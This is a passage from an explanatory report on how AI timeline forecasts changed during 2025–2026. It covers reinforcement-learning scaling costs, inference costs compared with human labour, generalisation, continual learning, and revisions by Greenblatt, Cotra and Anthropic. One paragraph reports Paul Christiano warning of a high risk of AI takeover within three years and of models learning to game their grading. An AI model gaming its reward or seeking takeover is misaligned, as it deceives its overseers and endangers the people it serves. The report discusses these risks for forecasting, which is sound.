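| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord thought the step from o1 to o3 might have been like the first row. By July 2025, a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size and running them on five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In a later online discussion, Ord expected the appreciable slowdown in 2027 and later more than in 2026.

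### Replies on efficiency

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied mainly that the evidence was thin. OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, there were few data points, and outsiders did not know the details of the training.

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the charts. If 100 times more training adds 33 points, as Ord's rounded percentages imply, then adding 60 points takes about 4,300 times more training, rather than the 10,000 times in the rule of thumb. The figure of a million falls to about 280,000. The scale-up would still be unaffordable in both cases.

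Better algorithms could make a larger difference. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, though the experiment used much less computation than o1 or o3. If companies could double the slope at full scale, the 10,000-fold increase in computation would shrink to 100-fold, and the million-fold increase to 1,000-fold. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Even so, a 1,000-fold increase from Grok 4's level would multiply the total training cost by about 500, so better algorithms would weaken Ord's conclusion but not overturn it.

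Epoch AI also argued that reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they could not solve before. It agreed with Ord that when a model can already solve a problem by thinking for long enough, extra thinking is often a more efficient way to improve than extra training. But earlier models could not solve many of METR's tasks however long they thought. For those tasks, no amount of inference can substitute for the training, so the 10,000-to-100 exchange rate does not apply.

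Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had at first agreed with Ord, addressed the information argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). In practice, reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and it sometimes produces strong gains in ten. It should be hopelessly slow if the number of bits were what mattered.

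Millidge's explanation is that the few bits from reasoning training are all about whether an attempt succeeds. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with success. One piece of evidence is that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token supplies far more bits but works less well than rewarding success.

Under this defence, reinforcement learning can still change a model only slightly, so it works when pretraining has already brought the model close to having the skill. Companies therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples of the behaviour they want. A task that requires a great deal of new knowledge would still be out of reach.

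Gains did continue. In January 2026, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that major improvements were coming from more computation for reinforcement learning, as they had predicted the previous June. According to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges about 40 benchmarks, had risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and was still rising at that faster rate in July 2026.

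Some of the progress in 2026 came from sources other than reasoning training, though. Anthropic's Mythos delivered about six months' worth of improvement in three months, and Wiblin thinks the most likely reason is that Anthropic had pretrained a much bigger model. Ord's arithmetic about information is still sound, but the limit he drew from it had not slowed AI progress by late 2026. He expected most of the slowdown from 2027 onward, so his prediction has not yet been fully tested.

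### Whether the gains came from longer thinking

A reasoning model can improve because training makes it better at each step, or because it takes more steps. The difference matters because extra steps add to the cost of every use. Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025).

The method compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, as its presumed starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The gap between that line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's token count, is the gain from better reasoning. The rest of the improvement is the gain from thinking for longer.

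| Benchmark | Gain from better reasoning | Gain from longer thinking | Longer thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the larger gain took up to 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI researchers had earlier suggested a roughly even split for the same two models. They had attributed all of the reasoning model's gain with thinking switched off to training. But even then, its answers were about twice as long as the older model's, and Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

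Ord's data cover a single pair of models, and Ord says that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important. Dividing the credit between training and the use of more tokens is also somewhat artificial, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The larger gain, from using more tokens, therefore depended on the training too. The percentages are better evidence about who has to pay for the gains, and when, than about what caused them.

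Forecasters worried that such a boost might happen only once. 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2026 that companies could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but that the world did not have enough chips to go on to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. The same worry applied to METR's trend. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out that METR's graph left out what the work cost. Models had become about 4,000 times larger over seven years and ran about 100,000 times as often on each task. If the longer time horizons came from higher spending, agents might end up costing more than the engineers they were supposed to replace.

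### Cost compared with a human's

Early in 2026, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposed measuring AI's cost as a share of what a human would charge for the same work. Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour, and an AI costs $3 to run on a task that would take the engineer one hour and $48 on a task that would take 16. The AI's cost rises sixteenfold but stays at 3% of the engineer's, so the increase does not show that AI is becoming less affordable. Only a rise in that percentage reduces the room for further increases in spending.

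The post illustrated the idea with made-up data, and its author only suspected that most progress in 2025 had been of the affordable kind. Anders Cairns Woodruff then tested the idea for Redwood Research using METR's data. Woodruff compared the cost of each model's successful runs on tasks near its 50% time horizon with the cost of having humans do the same tasks. Wiblin reports that the AI cost stayed around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew from minutes to hours.

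Woodruff also tried counting only successes that cost less than a set cap. Even when the cap was 1/32 of what a human would cost, the time horizon after 2024 doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap. If extravagant spending had driven the trend, the cap should have slowed it sharply.

The disagreement with Ord is mostly about how to calculate the hourly cost. Ord found the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped improving much, and divided it by that horizon. Some of that budget pays for occasional successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so this method overstates the cost of an hour of AI work. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but under Ord's method the model needed a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Woodruff estimated that the method overstates the cost by a factor of 9 to 64,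 depending on the model.

Woodruff's figures have their own bias, because a model may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed runs raised the cost for some early reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend. Woodruff also had to estimate most costs from token counts and list prices. These problems make the 3% uncertain, but a steady percentage would be hard to explain if costs were growing faster than the size of the tasks.

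Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen too. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so according to Epoch AI the total cost fell only about threefold. Over eight months, that is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's general estimate of five to ten times. At a tenfold annual drop, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

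Such estimates may make AI look better than it is, because companies get part of the saving by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that prices for a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Watkins (August 2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, described the same pattern in business, where old abilities become cheap and the newest ones stay expensive. Falling prices therefore do more to spread an ability than to make it arrive sooner.

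For that date, Woodruff's 3% is the more useful number. Wiblin points out that a company could spend about 30 times more per task before AI cost as much as a person. Spending that much would bring a one-off gain, possibly a small one, but it would make AI more capable than the current trend implies. In January Wiblin had argued that AI was on its way to becoming uneconomical. By July he had withdrawn much of that argument and no longer expected the cost of longer thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that Woodruff had analysed only one benchmark. Ord may still be right about where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains came from, but later evidence has counted strongly against the inference that further gains would soon become unaffordable.

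### Whether skill spreads to messy work

By late 2025 reasoning models had become much better at maths, logic and code, but they still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had made them expect advanced AI later. The employee had thought that skill at tasks with checkable answers might carry over to other work and lead to very rapid progress, but now considered this more or less ruled out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

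Ord had suggested a reason. Pretraining a model to be good at physics also teaches it about fashion and the Ming dynasty, because its training text comes from across the internet, so a better physics score used to indicate improvement in many other areas. Reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks that companies choose to train on. Ord compared this with DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, benchmark scores are a weaker measure of general ability than they were before o1, since companies train hardest on the kinds of work that benchmarks measure.

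Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar conclusion from how AI companies spend their money. In December 2025 they were paying suppliers to create environments where AI could practise using web browsers and building financial models in Excel. Patel took this as a sign that the companies expected models to remain poor at generalising. But a company that expected general ability to arrive soon could still train its current products to make good spreadsheets, because customers pay for that work.

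In another of Patel's examples, a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next task would need another training run. Most jobs consist of many small tasks like this, and people learn them without a separate course for each.

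### What the coding agents changed

In November and December 2025, programmers began handing over whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Wiblin describes games and apps that the model built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. The best explanation he had seen was that more data and computation had made mistakes rarer at each step, until the model could finish a long task without making a mistake that ruined it.

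Agents thus became useful without the broad transfer of skill to untrained tasks that many people had thought necessary. Their usefulness was not evidence of such transfer, because Anthropic had trained its models specifically to work on their own. Whether skill transfers matters for forecasts of a Superhuman Coder, which may need only more training on coding, and matters more for forecasts of AGI, which requires competence at work that is much harder to practise.

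Evidence on messier work is mixed. Wiblin collected these results in July 2026:

| Test | What AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time; in September 2025 the best models had beaten humans about 40% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human could make over $60,000 |
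| AI Village | Real projects, such as fundraising and events | $2,000 for charity; an event in a park that 23 people attended |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable 5 completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real business | Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real business | Its bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

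AI now scores well on GDPval, which includes work by estate agents and financial advisers, so its strengths extend well beyond code and maths. OpenAI's original study used human graders, but the newer scores come from AI graders, which may be more generous to AI. The scores also do not show whether the skill spread from training on maths and code, because companies have been training models on office work too.

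Scores are much lower when AI has to work out for itself what needs doing. The Stockholm café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes failed to order food, bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them, and made up a floor plan for a permit application. The losses are weak evidence of poor management, since many cafés run by people fail and most of the San Francisco shop's money went on rent. No human manager ran an identical shop for comparison.

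Patel and the companies disagree about whether training on enough separate tasks would cover most jobs. Millidge thinks that pretraining does not generalise far either, and only appears to because internet text contains so many kinds of task. If he is right, companies could broaden reinforcement learning in the same way, by adding more kinds of task. Patel would reply that no collection of tasks can include an unfamiliar problem that comes up at a particular firm next week.

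Nobody outside the companies knows which view is right. Wiblin found no measurement showing whether the gap between clean and messy tasks was growing or shrinking, and considered this one of the most important open questions for forecasters. AI's later proofs of famous mathematical conjectures do not answer it, because maths is where reinforcement learning should work best. There is still little public evidence for the hope of early 2025 that training on maths and code would improve AI at everything else without separate training.

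### Learning on the job

Patel's best-known objection came earlier, in June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). It was based on over a hundred hours spent trying to make language models useful for producing a podcast. Patel rated the models about five out of ten at tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips, and they did not get better with practice. A new human editor might start worse, but would notice what the audience liked and improve over the months. Researchers call this ability continual learning.

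Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one, who has to play from the notes without ever having touched the instrument. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. A language model similarly starts each session without what it learned in the last one, unless someone wrote it down. Patel had seen Claude Code undo an improvement it had made earlier with him because the automatic summary of the session left out the reason for it.

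For this reason Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in 2025, companies would automate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up receipts, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if the problem were solved, thousands of copies of an AI could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, so the system as a whole might become superintelligent without any new algorithm.

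Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less worried. He argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that better use of existing tools would cover much of the gap. Patel had said that models began to write well in his style after he corrected a few paragraphs. Mowshowitz suggested that Patel could save a set of such corrections and supply them every time, and that a programmer could leave a comment in the code explaining why an improvement should stay. He added that people also take a lot of time to train, citing an estimate from Claude, which he found reasonable, that they spend an hour learning for every two hours they work.

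Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's essay but denied that human learning was different in kind, since people at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples than people did to learn the same thing, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks, because software agents were failing at jobs that took people three hours, too short a time for a newcomer to learn much.

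Kokotajlo, who gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, expected AI coders to speed up the research needed to achieve it. Patel called this "super implausible" in December 2025. He argued that researchers had been looking for such a learning algorithm for most of a century, and that the automated researchers expected to find it would themselves lack a child's ability to learn. His objection assumes that an AI must have an ability before it can help invent it. Engineers often build machines that do things the engineers can't, so the objection is weaker than it sounds, though a system that learns poorly might not be able to do several years of original research.

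In the same essay Patel predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, but that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years. That was consistent with the earlier date of 2032. He expected the ability to improve gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had, so he did not think the first company to make progress would leave the others behind.

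Models still have this weakness. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel doubted that models now needed much less data to learn a skill, and thought that companies had mostly given them wider and better data. Wiblin likewise knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain the coding agents.

But the weakness has held back AI's commercial value much less than Patel expected. In December 2025, Patel predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, and Wiblin thought it and OpenAI were together on course for more than $200 billion by December. An AI that completely replaces an employee may still need to remember what it learned last month, and Patel's even-odds bets for 2028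 and 2032 are still open.

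## Individual researchers and company leaders who changed their dates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shared some of the doubts about reinforcement learning and quantified their effect on his forecast. He usually forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, meaning that an AI company could dismiss all its researchers and engineers and slow down by only about 5%.

| When Greenblatt gave the forecast | Chance of full automation by the start of 2029 | Constant yearly chance this implies |
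|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | 7% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 5% |
| April 2026 | about 26% | 10% |

The first and last forecasts look the same, but by April 2026 the deadline was less than three years away instead of four.

### Greenblatt's later dates in 2025

Greenblatt was one of several researchers who moved their dates earlier around the time of o3. In January 2025 he gave a 20% chance that within two years AI would help an AI company's staff as much as if they all worked ten times as fast. A critic thought AI short of AGI could deliver a twofold gain at most, because research depends mainly on chips for experiments and on knowing which ideas to try. Greenblatt replied that most of the labour was engineering, and that companies would gladly take on fast, cheap engineers. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000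 a year.

He also thought that companies might scale up reinforcement learning enough for METR's 50% time horizon to reach eight hours by the summer. In August he published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By then companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, but no very large jump in capabilities had followed. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term, though the faster pace in 2025 might have reflected a one-time gain from o3.

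Greenblatt told a reader of Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 prompted him to write up his update but was not its main cause. The passing of time was not the main cause either. With a constant yearly chance, eight uneventful months would have lowered his estimate from 25% to about 21.5%, but he lowered it to 15%.

He thought full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require the time horizon to double every 96 days, which he gave a 25% chance. After that, he expected AI to take well over a year to become able to do all of an AI company's research engineering, and perhaps another three to 18 months to be able to do the rest of the research.

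His longer-range forecasts changed less. His estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because a year of steady progress made him more confident that the trend would last. He separately said his median had moved back about two years, from January 2032 to January 2034. But he had partly reconstructed the 2032 date, which is a year earlier than the median in his August post, so small differences between his dates mean little.

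Reasoning models explain a large part of this move. Greenblatt had given extra weight to very early dates because he thought reinforcement learning might produce a leap, and he removed much of that weight when it did not.

### Why he moved back

Greenblatt moved his forecast back toward earlier dates, mostly in February 2026, and told Redwood Research's readers in April. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had performed better than he expected, and then Opus 4.6 did too. He had also seen AI complete very large software projects with little help.

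Some of this evidence came from his own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that might take people three to 30 years, along with an hour or two's worth of written guidance. The agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a research task where people had already found most of the easy improvements, the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

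Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on easily checked software to be about four times METR's figure, but it turned out to be about 20 times. He thought he had missed that easy checking helps in two ways. A company can use the checks to train the model, and the finished model can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them. In August he had given only a 10% to 15% chance that doubling times would shorten dramatically before AI could do month-long tasks. He now thought this shortening had begun for easily checked software.

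One reader of the Redwood Research post agreed that timelines should be shorter but attributed part of the gains to how easily these projects can be split into pieces. A large team of people who each knew little about the whole could have done them too. If that is the main reason, the gains will not carry over well to research in which somebody has to understand the whole problem at once.

Greenblatt did not attribute the whole update to reinforcement learning. He expected training computation to increase greatly in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining. He thought good judgement came largely from pretraining and was improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities.

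Greenblatt's median for "AI R&D parity" was now early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined parity as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Her median was early 2030. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after his median for parity, but he expected a gap of only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. The medians are further apart than the typical wait between the events because both distributions have a long tail of late dates.

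### What a fourfold speedup would mean

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Greenblatt responded three days later with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey but published little about the questions. Greenblatt took the strongest reading, that the company would gain as much from AI as from having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it.

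If he came to believe that, his median for an Automated Coder would move from about four years away to 1.3, or from spring 2030 to summer 2027. His median for AI R&D parity would move from five years away to two and a half. These changes would come mostly from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and less from expecting it to improve faster. Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 for an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's update that month.

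He did not believe it. His own estimate was 1.55 times for all technical staff and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. To see what such numbers do to the pace of AI, he used a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends on the speed of labour *L* and the supply of chips for experiments *C*:

algorithmic progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. With the supply of chips unchanged, overall progress is therefore multiplied by ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓.

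| Speedup of staff | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 times | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough. He did not trust the formula for speedups above about thirtyfold and was unsure of the exponent. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.55, a fourfold speedup would raise overall progress by only about a third.

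A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the survey compared working with Mythos to working with no AI, while existing forecasts already assumed that staff used AI. But Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 also uses no AI as its baseline, so the gap between the two figures is real. The commenter also doubted that any evidence would persuade Greenblatt. He replied that he talked to Anthropic employees and used the model himself, and that he thought well-informed employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

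### Company leaders in early 2025

The heads of the largest AI companies sounded most confident in January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful AI within two or three years. None gave a probability distribution. By March Hassabis was saying five to ten years, so any single remark is weak evidence.

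Amodei forecast "two to three years" twice, 20 months apart, but for different milestones. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he was talking about an AI that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. By 2025 he meant one that outperformed Nobel Prize winners. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* compared the repeated forecast with Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars, but Amodei's later date was for a much harder milestone, so it doesn't show that his first forecast was wrong.

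Company leaders have inside knowledge, but they also have a reason to impress investors. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described automated AI research by March 2028 as an internal goal and said that the date might be quite wrong.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic went further than its competitors. In November 2025 Greenblatt examined its forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found no other AI company with official AGI timelines. The forecast was for "powerful AI", which Amodei had described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic's certainty depended on the document:

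- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.
- In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and that it would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.
- In a blog post about that submission, Anthropic said that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and wrongly attributed this wording to Amodei's essay.

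Only the blog post gives a firm date. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt took this to mean about a 50% chance by early 2027, and put the chance at 6% himself.

He proposed counting the forecast as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. To allow an earlier check, he compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027.

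| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Work that AI usually completes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks of 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | | Nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Nearly all AI research |

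Greenblatt expected AI to reach only about the level in the March 2026 row by December 2026. He based this on METR's trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of the year. A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that doubling times had shortened. The commenter said the gold medals OpenAI's and Google's models won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were consistent with a doubling time of about three and a half months.

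The commenter was right about the pace. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, more than seven months ahead of Greenblatt's trend. Greenblatt estimated that AI was already speeding up research engineering at Anthropic by 1.75 times in April, the figure he had forecast for December. That is also close to the 1.8 in the March row, so Anthropic's forecast was roughly on track for a few months.

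It then seems to have fallen behind. Greenblatt halved METR's time horizons to estimate the length of tasks that models could do inside a company. By that method, the best models' horizons of 12 to 24 hours in July 2026 would become 6 to 12 hours, far short of the two weeks needed to match the June row. By then, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the top models well, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

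As of December 2026, the forecast of powerful AI in early 2027 is still open but unlikely to come true. AI has clearly met one part of Amodei's description, proving unsolved theorems. But Greenblatt ranks powerful AI above a Superhuman AI Researcher, and in November the AI Futures Project still expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to reach both milestones almost at once.

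In March 2025 Amodei made an easier prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened on time, though he thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. In autumn 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code at Anthropic, but employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### Ajeya Cotra's registered forecasts

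Cotra changed her mind earlier than Greenblatt did and was more exact about her mistakes. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away. Around the start of 2025, she gave the tenfold staff speedup that Greenblatt was forecasting a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the chance that anyone could afford to train transformative AI was about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. Her 2025 probabilities are about five times higher, partly because the tenfold speedup is an easier milestone.

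Her reason was that agents were improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. In 2023 and 2024 she had helped fund benchmarks made of such tasks. She had thought AI would take two to three years to master them, but 12 to 18 months now looked likely. A reader objected that the models available before o3 almost never solved Cybench problems that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and guessed that an ordinary specialist would need hours.

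She had expected that by then an AI assistant would be able to book her flights and restaurants, but none could do it well enough for her to use. She said that if she had seen both such an assistant and the benchmark gains, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

She also answered the AI Digest survey a week before o3. In January 2026, Cotra (2026) found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue, forecasting $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. The revenue error was partly due to an incorrect starting figure in the survey. With the correct figure and the same growth rate, she would have forecast about $24 billion.

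For the end of 2026, she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. She gave a 10% chance that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts in every domain.

The first of these lasted seven weeks. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

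She traced the error to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Extending METR's trend from about five hours gave 16 hours by the end of 2026 using the trend since 2019, 43 hours using the trend since 2024, and 54 hours using the trend in 2025 alone. She had chosen a number near the bottom of that range, and concluded that she should have relied on the latest year instead of the last seven.

Cotra also argued that growth could be even faster. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length by dividing them up. She doubted that this would work completely, since breaking down a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

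She left her 10% estimate for AI research unchanged. Other forecasters had told her in January that it was too high, but by March she thought it was about right because she could no longer find a trend that ruled it out.

In August she revisited ten other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given each of the easier tasks about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and each of the harder ones about 20%.

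| Area | Easier task | Status in mid-August | Harder task | Status in mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | A children's party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
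| Making games | A crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Maths | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

She expected AI to complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of December, and it had nearly done so with four and a half months left. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think she had to raise the chance of automated AI research by the same proportion, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those. AI failed most clearly at the wedding task, which needs reliable judgement over months.

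### Karpathy and Christiano

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reversed his position the fastest. In October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents good enough to work as employees were about a decade away. He said they lacked general competence and could not use computers well. Like Patel, he thought they needed to be able to keep learning, and he considered reinforcement learning a very poor way to teach them. By the end of December he had changed his mind about coding agents, after using models released since the interview.

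His October forecast covered much more than code, so the reversal did not refute it. But it showed that his objections to the training method were a poor guide to when that method would produce something useful. Many people who shortened their timelines that winter were also responding to agents they had tried themselves.

Paul Christiano helped develop the training of language models from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. He did not give a date for AGI, but a high risk of takeover by late 2029 implies a good chance that AI will be capable of one by then.

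### Long timelines that did not depend on benchmarks

Ege Erdil, now at Mechanize, had the longest timeline of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue. He expected AI that could do 99% of remote jobs to take 40 years, compared with Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's four. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, he and Lifland disagree largely about how much can be learned from benchmark scores. The lack of a further jump in mid-2025 therefore gave him little reason to lengthen his timeline.

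Revenue and finished work should matter more to Erdil than benchmark scores. The growth of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 is therefore stronger evidence against his position than any FrontierMath score, although even a very large AI industry could still be far from doing nearly every remote job.

By spring 2025, few sceptics still thought AGI was 40 years away. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, observed that spring that "long" timelines had become short. People known for doubting that AGI was close were now talking about a decade or two, which would once have sounded aggressive. One online forecaster considered the excitement about o1 and o3 "very overblown" and expected another AI winter if that was right, but still thought AGI would take only about ten years.

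## The AI Futures Project's revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

Like most of these forecasters, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. It published its models and reasons each time, so readers can often tell whether a date changed because of new evidence or because the project had altered its model.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main causes of the change |
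|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Two new ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |

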